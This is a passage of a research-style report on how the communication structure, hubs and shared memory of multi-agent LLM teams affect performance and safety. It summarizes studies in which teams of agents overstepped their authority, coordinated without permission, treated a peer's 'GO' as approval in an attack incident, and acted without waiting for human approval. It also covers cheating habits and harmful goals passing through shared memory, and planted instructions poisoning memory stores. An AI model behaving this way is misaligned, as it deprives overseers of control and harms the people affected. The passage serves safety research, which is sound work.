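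Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested this idea with people in 2012 and found the opposite. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 searched a map for the most productive place to drill for oil. Each person could see the choices and scores of three others. Networks with short paths between people outperformed those with long paths, even though the map had the kind of peaks that should have favoured a slow spread of information. People didn't follow the simulation's simple copying rule, and the network affected how much they explored. Like Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's naming games, the experiment varied the arrangement of links but not their number.

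The studies disagree largely because their members differed in how readily they gave up their own search when they saw something better. Language models may behave more like the simulated agents than the people, since most of Vaid's agents copied a teammate's accepted cheat after a single exposure, and Anthropic's groups often settled on the apparent consensus too early. If so, sparse networks would be better for long searches with many dead ends, and dense ones when time is short. To find out, researchers would need to run the drilling task, or something like it, with current agents.

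### The tax by type of task

Agents should lose almost no performance from communicating less when the work divides into parts they can finish and check separately, such as searching different directories for security flaws. These agents need a list of who is doing what, and perhaps a place to report results, but they don't need to read each other's reasoning. Replacing a mesh with a star also reduced performance only slightly on average in the scaling study, though it lowered performance by 5 points in the planning game.

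Reducing communication can improve performance when every agent has the same material and the question is short, because extra links between agents then mostly spread mistakes and use up the budget. Tasks with a strict order of steps also go better with less communication, but mainly because one agent should do the whole task. Splitting such a task among isolated agents gave the worst results of all.

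Restricting communication greatly reduces performance when the right decision depends on combining facts that different agents hold, and this loss may grow as models get better at discussion. The loss is probably also large when agents work on software whose parts keep changing in ways that affect each other, though there is less evidence for this. Isolating agents lowered performance by about 5 points on small software fixes, but nobody has measured the effect on a large shared project.

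A real job usually mixes these types. A coding team might need open discussion while its members agree on how the parts fit together, but very little discussion while each member writes its own part. An operator who loosens the limits for the first stage and tightens them for the second could lose much less performance than one who applies the same limits throughout.

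## Which structures make groups of agents behave better or worse?

Restricting communication can make agents behave worse as well as lower their performance. A serious problem with compartmentalization is that an agent that sees only a fragment of a task may miss the reason to refuse it or object. In experiments published in 2026, splitting a task among agents often made harmful results more likely. No network layout was safest in every setting, and some newer models behaved well in almost all layouts.

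### What a fragment hides

Suppose four agents work on a harmful request, each decides independently whether to refuse, and a single refusal stops it. If each agent sees the whole request and refuses half the time, the request gets through 6% of the time. If each sees only a fragment and refuses 5% of the time, it gets through 81% of the time. Adding agents creates more chances to catch a problem only if those agents can recognize it.

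In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that operate a desktop computer. The instructions in their 300 tasks were harmless, but following them could do harm, for example by forwarding a document that contained passwords. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did something harmful in at least one of three attempts on 73% of the tasks. When GPT-5 split the tasks into steps and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried them out, the figure was 93%.

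To find out why, Ding and colleagues picked 43 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had consistently refused alone but never refused in the team, and ran it alone on them again. It did harm on 28% of them when it received the user's original instruction, and on 79% when it received the orchestrator's full list of steps instead. Choosing tasks that had already shown the contrast exaggerates the difference. But the model saw every step in the list, so it lacked the user's own statement of what the steps were for. It couldn't infer this from the steps either. When the researchers had it try and then gave it the instruction it inferred, it did harm on 86% of the tasks.

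Delegating larger pieces of work helped somewhat. In a separate test on 80 tasks, the orchestrator refused 5 when it delegated at most two actions at a time and 15 when it delegated the whole job at once. Describing the whole job probably made the harm easier to recognize.

### Teams compared with single agents

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, compared teams of agents with single agents running on the same model. They used 12 ordinary business tasks in which a less ethical solution could bring better business results.

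In ten of the tasks, a team of consultants answered a client's request for a proposal. Each request was based on conduct that a US federal agency had penalized, such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. Managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and one agent wrote the final proposal. The single agent got the same request and a list of the roles, and was told to simulate a discussion among them.

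In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One program had to recommend the 50 news articles that would get the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to get more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. A project manager divided the work among programmers, who approved each other's code.

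For the software, the researchers measured the share of misinformation and of missed sepsis cases. Seven models graded the proposals on business value and ethics. The ethics rubric was based on Claude's constitution, the principles Anthropic publishes for its models, so a low score means a proposal departed from those principles.

Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents. In the consulting tasks, single agents led by 2.92 points on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and refusals scored well on ethics, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Crowdworkers also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, while model raters gave 0.85 and 0.42. Only one crowdworker rated each proposal,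 but a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0004).

The transcripts suggest that narrow assignments were partly to blame. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those working on financial projections or web searches did their tasks without considering the ethics. In one news team, one agent wrote documentation that promised to minimize misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked false stories higher. Misinformation made up 88% of that team's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent.

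Agents that did object often had no effect. In the consulting teams, the other agents ignored the objectors' emails and then stopped writing to them, so teammates rather than the operator cut them off. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One reviewer approved a plan that maximized misinformation, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. These findings come from reading transcripts, so they don't show how much each cause contributed.

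Shen, Zhu and colleagues also sampled 90 consulting organizations of 3 to 16 agents, including hierarchies, hubs, flat teams and random networks. Structure had little effect, though hierarchies and hubs scored slightly lower on both ethics and business value. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics had a clearer effect. In the software tasks, ethics scores fell from about 0.95 for a single agent to between 0.75 and 0.85 for teams of two, four or eight, so most of the decline came from splitting the work between even two agents.

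Changing the model had a much larger effect in two of the three kinds of task. The table shows how far teams differed from single agents, with all scores scaled from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consulting | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| News recommendation | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |

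In consulting and sepsis treatment, the teams' business advantage nearly disappeared along with the ethics gap, which suggests that much of the advantage had come from solutions the newer model avoided. In news recommendation, the gap remained because Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more ethical by the same amount. With GPT-4.1, there was no gap between teams and single agents, but only because both scored poorly.

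### Star, chain and mesh in three environments

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave the same deliberately harmful user requests to a single agent and to teams of four specialists that used a web browser, wrote code or operated a desktop computer. The table shows how often agents running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed the harmful task.

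| Layout | Browser (100 tasks) | Code (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| Star | 31% | 18% | 9% |
| Chain | 16% | 43% | 16% |
| Mesh | 7% | 21% | 14% |

The star was the most harmful layout in the browser and the least harmful team layout in the other two environments. Hagag and colleagues suggest that this difference depends on what the agents could see. In the browser, the star's orchestrator gave each specialist isolated instructions, while agents in the mesh saw the whole goal and could refuse it. Mesh teams refused 78% of requests at the planning stage, compared with 45% for star teams. In the code chain, the request passed through design, coding, review and testing, and may have come to look like an ordinary specification along the way.

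This explanation doesn't fit every result, since the mesh was no safer than the star for code. The desktop differences are only a few tasks each, so they are weak evidence about which layout is best there.

The division of work also affected how many harmful tasks the agents completed. In browser tasks, an orchestrator that delegated to one general-purpose agent completed 3–5% of the harmful tasks, fewer than a single agent working alone. An orchestrator with two specialists completed 38%. In coding tasks, every kind of delegation increased harm.

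Shared memory had no consistent effect. The researchers compared private memory with a full shared record of every agent's actions, observations and reasoning. In the code environment, sharing the record raised the harm rate in the star from 18% to 24% and lowered it in the mesh from 21% to 15%. Differences of this size could be due to chance, and those in the other environments were smaller. In the browser mesh, keeping memory private reduced success on legitimate tasks from 98% to 81% but barely reduced harm, from 8% to 7%.

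Newer models with stronger safety training were much less sensitive to the layout. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the code tasks in any configuration, while Qwen3-VL completed 9% of the harmful browser tasks alone and 40% with two specialists. The study didn't test monitors, or agents that turn harmful without a malicious user, so it doesn't show which layout best prevents agents from developing bad habits.

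### Does topology matter more than the model?

In a May 2026 position paper, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues argue that topology matters more than a model's size or alignment. Each agent changes the information that the next one receives, so the order of the agents can affect the result. If a team reaches a different decision when the risk manager goes before the consumer advocate than when it goes after, tests of each agent alone can't predict what the team will do.

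The evidence comes from 5,760 invented loan applications. Four agents with fixed roles (regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate) either worked in a chain or gave independent verdicts to a judge. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the chain approved between 36% and 95% of the applications, depending only on the order of the agents. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the range was 72% to 93%. The large model's agents agreed with each other more than 99.9% of the time and corrected under 0.1% of errors, while the small model's agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors.

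Independent verdicts removed the effect of order but led the small model's judge to approve 98% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. Approval rates for different demographic groups became almost equal, but the system had stopped distinguishing good risks from bad ones. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that changing the topology replaces one kind of failure with another.

The experiments show that order can matter a lot, but not that it matters more with larger models. The range between orders shrank from 59 percentage points to about 22 with the larger model, although the paper says at one point that the effect strengthens with scale. The judge's problem also disappeared with the larger model, which approved 75% of applicants with low credit scores and 90% of those with high ones. The near-total agreement is harder to interpret. The first agent sees only the application,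 so if later agents almost never change its decision, the spread between orders should match the spread between roles working alone, but the paper describes the latter as much smaller.

The experiments also never varied the models' safety training, so they can't show that topology matters more than alignment. Hagag and colleagues' results support the claim that layout can greatly change how a given model behaves, but GPT-5.4's low harm rates in the browser and code tests count against the idea that alignment is secondary. The 90 consulting organizations also count against it, because structure had little effect there. The news recommendation task supports the position paper best, because using a better model didn't change the gap between teams and single agents.

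Bajaj and colleagues recommend testing a system with different orders and layouts before deployment, which makes sense even if topology isn't decisive.

### Giving every agent the purpose and the limits

An operator can restrict messages between agents and still tell each agent what the whole job is for and what it must not do. These instructions come from the operator, so they add no links between agents. They should include the user's original request, since the orchestrator's steps may not convey the request's purpose.

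Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, provide evidence that such statements can work. They gave single agents legitimate jobs, such as preparing to restore an earlier version of a company's software, and made an unauthorized action available. Agents overstepped the limits on their authority in 62% of 250 runs when a summary of their earlier work left those limits out, and in none of 250 matching runs that kept the limits in view. In four of the ten settings, agents overstepped in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the limits and in none when it kept them, so shortening the context was harmless in itself.

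Agents may therefore need only a short statement of the limits, not everything their teammates know. But in another part of the study, covering six other settings, agents that could see the limits still overstepped them in 9% of runs when an unauthorized action was available. They did so even without teammates to persuade them or set a bad example.

Knowing the purpose doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in most of Ding and colleagues' tasks even when it worked alone with the original instruction. Specific limits, such as whose approval an action needs, are probably more useful than a general aim such as minimizing misinformation. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026), another position paper, argues that software should store critical limits and check actions against them instead of relying on each agent to remember an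 instruction. It acknowledges that many limits are too vague or context-dependent to encode, and leaves some of those to human review.

Telling every agent the purpose sacrifices some secrecy. An operator who compartmentalizes for secrecy has to weigh that loss against the hazards of keeping agents ignorant. The same hazards arose among people at Oak Ridge, a wartime uranium site in Tennessee.

### A protected channel for objections

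An agent that recognizes a problem also needs to reach someone who will act on it. A protected channel would let every agent send objections to the operator or to a reviewer outside the team, and other agents couldn't block or edit them. For 16 agents, this takes 16 one-way links, none of which lets one agent influence another. The consulting agents could have used such a channel when their colleagues stopped emailing them.

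Shen, Zhu and colleagues did not test such a channel. They state that simple forms of review failed to close the ethics gap, but give no results for this. The closest evidence comes from agents answering questions together. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that discussion outperformed majority voting by a wider margin when agents were told not to withhold dissent.

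Agents may also give in to a majority while still retaining their original view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that the premise of an agent's original answer could still be detected in the model's internal activity while it stated the majority's answer, though this doesn't show that the agent believed the premise. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in to the majority on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't. The two versions of the test differed in other ways, but the result suggests asking agents to record any objections before they see others' answers, and keeping that record visible to them.

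A protected channel for objections may do little good if the reviewer can't tell which objections are sound, since many will be wrong. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three agents debated questions, and 39% of the debates ended in a two-to-one split. The lone agent was right in about a quarter of these splits. A classifier trained on features of the debates decided when to side with the lone agent, which raised overall accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. A language model acting as judge lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

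False alarms also add up across a team. If each of 16 agents wrongly objects to 2% of tasks, independently of the others, about 28% of tasks will draw at least one false objection. Stopping all work each time would slow the team considerably, but late objections may achieve little. Warnings from honest agents, for example, largely failed once the system had accepted a cheat. A compromise would be to let work continue after an objection but hold irreversible actions until the reviewer has read the objection.

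## What changes when one agent relays every message?

Cutting the direct links between workers usually leaves a star network, in which one orchestrator relays every message. Workers can then no longer influence each other directly, but the whole team depends on how the orchestrator selects, combines and rewords what they send.

### Why sparse networks turn into stars

Connecting 16 agents takes at least 15 links. The star, in which one agent is linked to all the others, is the only 15-link layout where every message arrives within two steps. One agent usually has to hand out tasks and collect results, so it needs a link to every worker. If the operator removes the links between workers, the remaining links form a star.

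The hub lies on the only path between any two workers, so it can drop, delay or reword anything one sends the other. It usually has to do some of this, because forwarding everything to everyone would recreate the mesh. The workers usually get only the hub's summary, which they can't compare with the originals. In a team of 16, the hub lies between all 105 pairs of workers, while an agent in a chain of the same size lies between at most 56 pairs.

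Suppose a bad habit is equally likely to start in any of the 16 agents, and the hub blocks 80% of the habits that start with a worker but passes its own on to everyone. A habit then reaches the rest of the team 25% of the time. A perfect filter would lower this to 6%, the chance that the habit starts at the hub. That chance is probably higher in practice, because the hub reads every worker's messages and so has more chances to pick up a bad habit.

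Experiments on the star layout have had mixed results. The star amplified errors the least in the scaling study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, but agents in a star completed harmful browser tasks more often than agents in any other layout that Hagag and colleagues tested.

### Who decides what the group thinks

A hub that collects opinions also has to combine them. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right if it forms views and goals and acts on them fairly consistently. They also argue that the group's view on a question can differ from what most members think, even though the group's views as a whole depend on the members' views.

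Suppose three agents are deciding whether to release a software patch. They all accept that the team should release it if and only if it is safe and the client has authorized it.

| | Is it safe? | Is it authorized? | Release it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them, which is known as the discursive dilemma. The orchestrator will release the patch if it asks about safety and authorization and draws the conclusion itself, but not if it asks each agent whether to release the patch. It could also ask about safety and release, and infer that the client never authorized the patch, although two of the three agents think the client did.

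List and Pettit proved in 2002 that better voting rules can't fully remove the problem. No rule can accept every consistent combination of individual views, count all members equally, treat all propositions alike and always produce a complete and consistent set of group views. A group that wants to be consistent must therefore sometimes overrule the majority, and whoever chooses the method can decide which majority view is overruled. Committee members can see the votes and argue about the procedure, but in a star only the orchestrator sees all the answers, and the workers may not know that there was a vote. Even an orchestrator with no agenda can change the result, because it has to choose how to phrase the question.

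If three agents each accept each premise 65% of the time, independently, the dilemma arises in 13% of decisions. In a very large group it arises almost every time, because most agents accept each premise but only 42% accept both. Copies of one model that answer alike will rarely produce it, so it matters more for mixed teams. An operator can take the choice away from the orchestrator by deciding in advance which questions the agents vote on. For risky actions, voting on the action itself is more cautious, because the action passes only if most agents accept both premises.

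### Agents that wait alone but not together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it and shut it down. One might hope that a team of corrigible agents would be corrigible too, but Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show that this doesn't follow. They build on a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an agent can act, wait for a person's decision or switch itself off. Acting is worth *u* to both the agent and the person, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows *u* but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

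1/(1 + e^(−*u*/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. The agent is unsure about *u*. If its beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is willing to wait exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

With σ = β = 1, the agent waits if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts if it expects more and switches itself off if it expects less. It is more willing to wait when it is more uncertain or when its overseer is more reliable.

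Agrawal and colleagues then consider two agents that each control one advertising campaign under the same manager. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, again with σ = β = 1. If both campaigns run, they share a budget and are together worth 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Either agent would wait if the other were switched off, because 0.48 is within the limit. The table shows each agent's expected gain when neither switches off, with agent 1's listed first.

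| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 can do slightly better by launching without asking, because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 also does better by launching. Both launching without asking is the only outcome in which neither agent gains by changing its own choice, although each expected about 0.4 from both waiting.

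Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the value of acting together is the sum of the separate values. In that case, any number of agents that would each wait alone will also wait together. They call this case "knife-edge" because even a small bonus for acting together removes the guarantee. When the values don't simply add up, an agent's choice depends on how much its action adds to what the other agent does. Suppose acting together brings a bonus of 0.15. An agent that expects its own action to be worth 0.40 would wait alone, but if it expects the other to act, its action adds 0.55 and it acts too. An agent that expected only 0.30 would still wait, because its action would add 0.45, which is within the limit.

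The agents in this model choose simultaneously, with no communication and no hub, so the model describes isolated workers better than an orchestrated team. Messages might help in some cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations' cyber-defence systems that each get 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. In either case, neither system gains by switching alone, so a message could be enough to settle on waiting. In the advertising example, a promise to wait wouldn't hold, because agent 1 would still gain by breaking it.

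The other agent may also be hostile. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, work out what a defending agent facing an adversary must believe about the game and the human's rationality to stay corrigible.

A hub could help by dividing the work so that the value of each part depends little on the others. A more direct solution is for software to block agents from acting until a person approves, because the problem arises only if they can act without asking.

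### Hubs that nobody designed

Hubs can also form when agents choose their own partners. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, let agents build networks over 100 steps while they answered questions or debated. Agents wrote messages to persuade others to connect, and each recipient decided how much text, how many rounds and how much reasoning effort to give the connection. Types of agent that already had more traffic attracted more, a pattern called preferential attachment. This happened partly because the software offered the busier types as partners more often, but the agents' own decisions also helped determine which type became central.

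Larger or newer models usually became more central than smaller or older ones, but an agent's role could outweigh its ability. Agents told to explain generally became more central than agents told to verify, even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model. In debates, proponents likewise became more central than opponents. A team that organizes itself this way may give the least influence to the agents that check its claims.

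Zhang and Krishnamurthy then froze the networks and followed information through five rounds of communication, averaging over 50 questions. They report that false claims from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network, while those from peripheral agents often stayed contained. Correct evidence also spread better from central agents. The paper's text describes the graph of these results as comparing central and peripheral sources, but the caption describes it as comparing networks with more and less reliable agents at the centre. This makes it hard to tell how much a source's position matters by itself.

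Reducing the traffic from the dominant type of agent to the other type modestly raised the share of correct answers where the dominant agents were less reliable, and gradually lowered it where they were more reliable. So whether a hub helps depends on which agent holds the position, and an operator has good reason to choose that agent instead of letting the team do it. But factual reliability isn't enough, because a hub that rarely makes mistakes could still pass on a bad disposition very effectively.

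### Trained to take orders

A hub's influence also depends on how readily other agents obey it. In its technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI says it trains its leading models to work in teams. A model can launch a few subagents, give them tasks and exchange information with them through an official tool. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator is an important reason they defer to other agents.

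OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives examples of this deference. One agent told the others to hold while it prepared to copy a dataset, and at least one of them reasoned that it should wait for permission. Another agent paused because it recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized. A peer then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent treated the message as authorization and continued. OpenAI had not put any of these agents in charge of the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that one agent nevertheless became a key coordinator and, while active, sent about 10% of all assignments on the agents' message board.

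Some agents refused to take part in the attack, so the deference was not universal. Its cause is uncertain. In its reports, OpenAI attributes the agents' unauthorized communication to generalization from multi-agent training, but it doesn't attribute the deference to that training. The evidence comes from reviewing the models' written reasoning during training, which can show when a behaviour appeared but not whether it would have appeared without that training. Anderson points out that Anthropic's agents also coordinated without permission in a separate incident, and says it would help to know whether they had similar training. He would find subagent training a less worrying explanation than a general strategy that models learn because it helps them succeed.

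If the explanation is right, workers trained to obey a hub may also obey any agent that writes like one. OpenAI is building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorized instructions. That should help against impostors, but not when the real hub goes wrong, because its instructions are authorized.

### Dividing the hub's powers

The best argument for a hub is that it makes a team easier to oversee. If each of 16 agents sends one message along each of its links, a monitor has 240 messages to read in a mesh but only 30 in a star. But the software that delivers messages can log them in any layout, so the operator can get a complete record without a hub. In a star, the log should include both what the workers sent and what the hub passed on, because comparing the two would show whether the hub is dropping objections or changing their meaning.

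It therefore makes sense to separate relaying from planning. Ordinary software could relay messages according to fixed rules, while an agent plans the work without being able to edit or block what others send. A teammate can't persuade the software to adopt a habit, but the software also can't recognize a bad idea in an otherwise normal message. If its rules let everything through, the team is effectively a mesh again. The planner would still have a lot of influence, since the workers expect to follow its instructions.

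The operator could also use several hubs with different jobs, such as one that assigns work, one that collects votes and one that receives objections. The agent that frames a question would then no longer count the answers. With three hubs linked to each other and to all 13 workers, the team has 42 links, compared with 15 in a star and 120 in a mesh. If each hub independently has a 5% chance of a serious fault, the chance that at least one is faulty is about 14%, up from 5% with a single hub, but the chance that all three are faulty is only about 0.01%. Hubs running on the same model may well share a fault, so 0.01% is probably too low. A habit could also spread between any two workers through any of the three hubs, so each hub would need its own filter.

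Human approval at the hub protects against a hub with bad aims, provided the person sees more than the hub's summary. People can't carefully approve 30 messages a round, so approval is most practical for a few decisions, such as those that start irreversible actions. Overloading the approver could also make agents less willing to wait. In the model that Agrawal and colleagues use, doubling β from 1 to 2 halves the range of expected values for which an agent waits, from ±0.5 to ±0.25. Approvals should reach workers through a channel that no agent can write to, so that workers can't mistake a peer's "GO" for a person's decision.

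## Can shared memory be divided and made to expire?

An operator can divide shared memory among teams and delete entries after a set time, and some products already do both. Dividing memory slows the spread of a habit because fewer agents read each entry. Expiry reliably ends a habit stored in memory only if each copy of an entry keeps the original's age. A rule strict enough to delete every copy also deletes many useful notes.

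### How agents remember between sessions

An agent starting a new session knows about earlier work only from stored text. The simplest kind is a note file, such as the progress notes kept by Carlini's team. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes stores that appear to the agent as folders, which it reads and edits with its ordinary file tools. With a retrieval store, software picks the entries for the agent. Summaries condense a long session into a few paragraphs. Standing instructions load at the start of every session, relevant or not. This may be why the self-spreading ideas studied by Papadopoulos and colleagues were passed on more often from instruction files than from ordinary ones.

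Agents often write new memories after reading old ones. For example, an agent may summarize a day's messages and later write a profile of the user from that summary. In one test in *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns.

A disposition can therefore persist after the agent that formed it is gone, even though the model's weights never change. *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a 2025 paper on agents that learn from experience, found that accumulated memory alone could weaken an agent's safety behaviour and lead to reward hacking. But notes don't always pass on a habit. Vaid's handover through notes kept cheating from carrying over almost entirely.

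*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a harmful goal could pass through memory from one agent to a second agent with ordinary instructions. The first agent's instructions made it misaligned, but it couldn't act on its goal in its own session. Across ten models, the second agent acted on the goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions stated the goal, and in 18% when they described only values. It never did so when the first agent had neutral instructions. The researchers had searched for instructions that produced this effect, so the results show that memory can carry a harmful goal between agents, but the rates don't estimate how often this would happen in normal use.

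Adding more notes didn't reliably weaken the goal's effect. With up to 100 unrelated sessions run between the two agents, the goal remained nearly as effective as at the start in five of the eight cases where memory grew substantially. In another case, a later agent wrote a warning that the entry was malicious, and the goal had no effect after that. Agents in these sessions could add entries but not delete them, so the test doesn't show what effect expiry would have had.

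Harmful entries can also come from outside the team. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) tracked planted instructions across 155 multi-session tasks and found that all five memory systems they tested were susceptible, though the effects varied a lot. Screening entries helps only partly. When Das and colleagues had a model check each note before storing it, the goal still got through in 27% of runs, down from 58%. The checker was worst at catching notes that looked like ordinary policies or lessons.

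### Scoping and partitioning

Multi-agent frameworks usually either share all memory or keep each agent's memory entirely separate, according to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026). Scoping and partitioning let agents share only some of their memory.

Scoping ties each entry to a task or role. For instance, a note about restarting the parser tests would reach only agents working on the parser. Partitioning gives each team its own store. If 16 agents form four teams of four, a bad note directly reaches 3 other agents instead of 15.

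Teams still need to exchange some lessons, so partitioned memory needs a rule for moving entries between stores. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that this rule specify who may share a private entry, what evidence they need, and how to record disagreement. Anthropic's stores could support such a rule. A session can use up to eight stores, each either read-only or writable, and the file system rejects writes to read-only ones. Each team could write to its own store and read from a common store that only a reviewer can change.

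### One design, step by step

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, designed a more detailed system for several people who share a set of agents. It works as follows:

1. The operator keeps two lists of permissions, which can change at any time. One records which agents each user may call on, and the other which resources, such as databases, each agent may use.
2. After an agent finishes a subtask, a model turns the conversation into short entries. Each gets permanent labels for its creation time, the user, the agents that contributed and the resources they used.
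3. A write policy decides whether an entry goes into the user's private memory or shared memory, and may first remove names or sensitive details.
4. When an agent later works for a user, the software finds the entries that the pair may see. An entry qualifies only if the user may currently call on every agent that contributed to it, and the agent now working may currently use every resource behind it.
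5. The software ranks these entries by similarity to the question and puts the best matches into the agent's context.

Suppose a testing agent writes an entry after reading both the test logs and a customer database. A documentation agent with access only to the logs can't see the entry. If the documentation agent later gains access to the database, it can see the entry until it loses that access.

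These rules protect confidential information, but they wouldn't necessarily stop a bad habit from spreading. A note recommending that agents skip slow tests might not use any restricted resource, in which case it would pass every check. To contain it, the operator would also have to label entries by team or task. The labels must carry over when an agent writes a new entry from an old one, or rewriting would remove the restrictions.

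Software can also fail to enforce its own access rules. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested a commercial memory service with separate scopes for agents, teams and customers. An agent without permission to read another team's memory could still fetch an entry from it by using the entry's identifier, because for those requests the software checked only which customer the agent belonged to. The company fixed the fault the next day, after which 36 repeated attempts all failed.

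### Leaks through conversation

A partition also fails if an agent that can read a store tells other agents what is in it. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, measured this with a test called MAMA (Multi-Agent Memory Attack). One agent in a team of four to six had a private document containing invented personal details. The team discussed a related question that didn't contain those details, while an attacker among them asked for information as though the task required it. The attacker saw only its neighbours' messages. The test used 25 tasks with 104 personal details, with up to ten rounds per run and three runs per configuration.

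The table shows the share of details that the attacker recovered in teams of six agents running on Llama 3.1 70B. Its averages weight every pair of agents equally, whereas the published averages weight each type of position equally, which makes the star look worse.

| Layout | Attacker next to target | Two steps away | Average over all pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mesh | 25% | – | 25% |
| Ring | 29% | 15% | 19% |
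| Star | 28% | 13% | 18% |
| Chain | 25% | 12% | 13% |

Adjacent agents leaked about the same amount in every layout, and leakage roughly halved when the attacker was two steps from the target instead of one. When the two were at opposite ends of the chain, the attacker recovered only 1%. Sparse layouts therefore leaked less mainly because they had fewer pairs of adjacent agents. If a store is meant to stay within a team, the operator should keep sensitive entries away from the agents that talk to other teams.

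A time limit on the conversation would have helped little, because most leaks happened in the first three or four rounds. The choice of model mattered more than the layout. GPT-4o leaked 1–5% on average in every layout, and the layouts ranked less consistently. Dates and places leaked most often, and identity numbers almost never did. Working habits rarely look sensitive, so agents might pass them on more readily than the averages suggest, although MAMA didn't test this.

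### How short must an entry's life be?

Suppose *r* agents read an entry each day, and each writes its content into a new entry with probability *p*. The entry then produces *rp* copies a day. If the software deletes every entry *L* days after someone writes it, each entry produces *rpL* copies over its lifetime on average. This is the content's reproduction number, so the content dies out on average if

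*L* < 1/(*rp*)

With *r* = 10 and *p* = 0.02, an entry produces 0.2 copies a day, so its lifetime must be below 5 days for the content to die out. At 4 days, each entry produces 0.8 copies, and the content disappears after an average of 4 copies in total. At 7 days, each entry produces 1.4 copies, and the content can keep spreading indefinitely even though the software deletes every entry on schedule.

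Partitioning allows entries to have longer lifetimes. If it cuts the readers of each entry from 10 a day to 2.5, the lifetime limit rises from 5 days to 20. Like the thresholds for spread along links, this condition describes only early growth.

Real expiry periods may be too long to meet this condition. GitHub (2026) announced that its coding assistant, Copilot, would keep memories for 28 days. With 10 readers a day, content would die out only if each reader had less than about a 0.36% chance of rewriting it.

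### Why copies must inherit their age

In the calculation above, each copy gets a new lifetime, so a habit can persist in copies after the original entry is deleted. Some systems also restart the original's timer. According to GitHub's documentation, the 28-day timer may reset whenever Copilot checks and uses an entry. An entry that agents use once a week on average, at random times, has only about a 2% chance of going unused for any given 28 days.

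Restarting a memory's expiry clock makes sense if the memory is still true. Copilot's memories about a repository cite the code that supports them, and agents check those citations before relying on a memory. In GitHub's tests with planted false memories, agents consistently noticed the contradictions and corrected them. But checking citations only tests whether a memory is true, not whether it encourages bad behaviour. For example, an accurate note that the quick test suite covers only a tenth of the files could still help other agents cheat.

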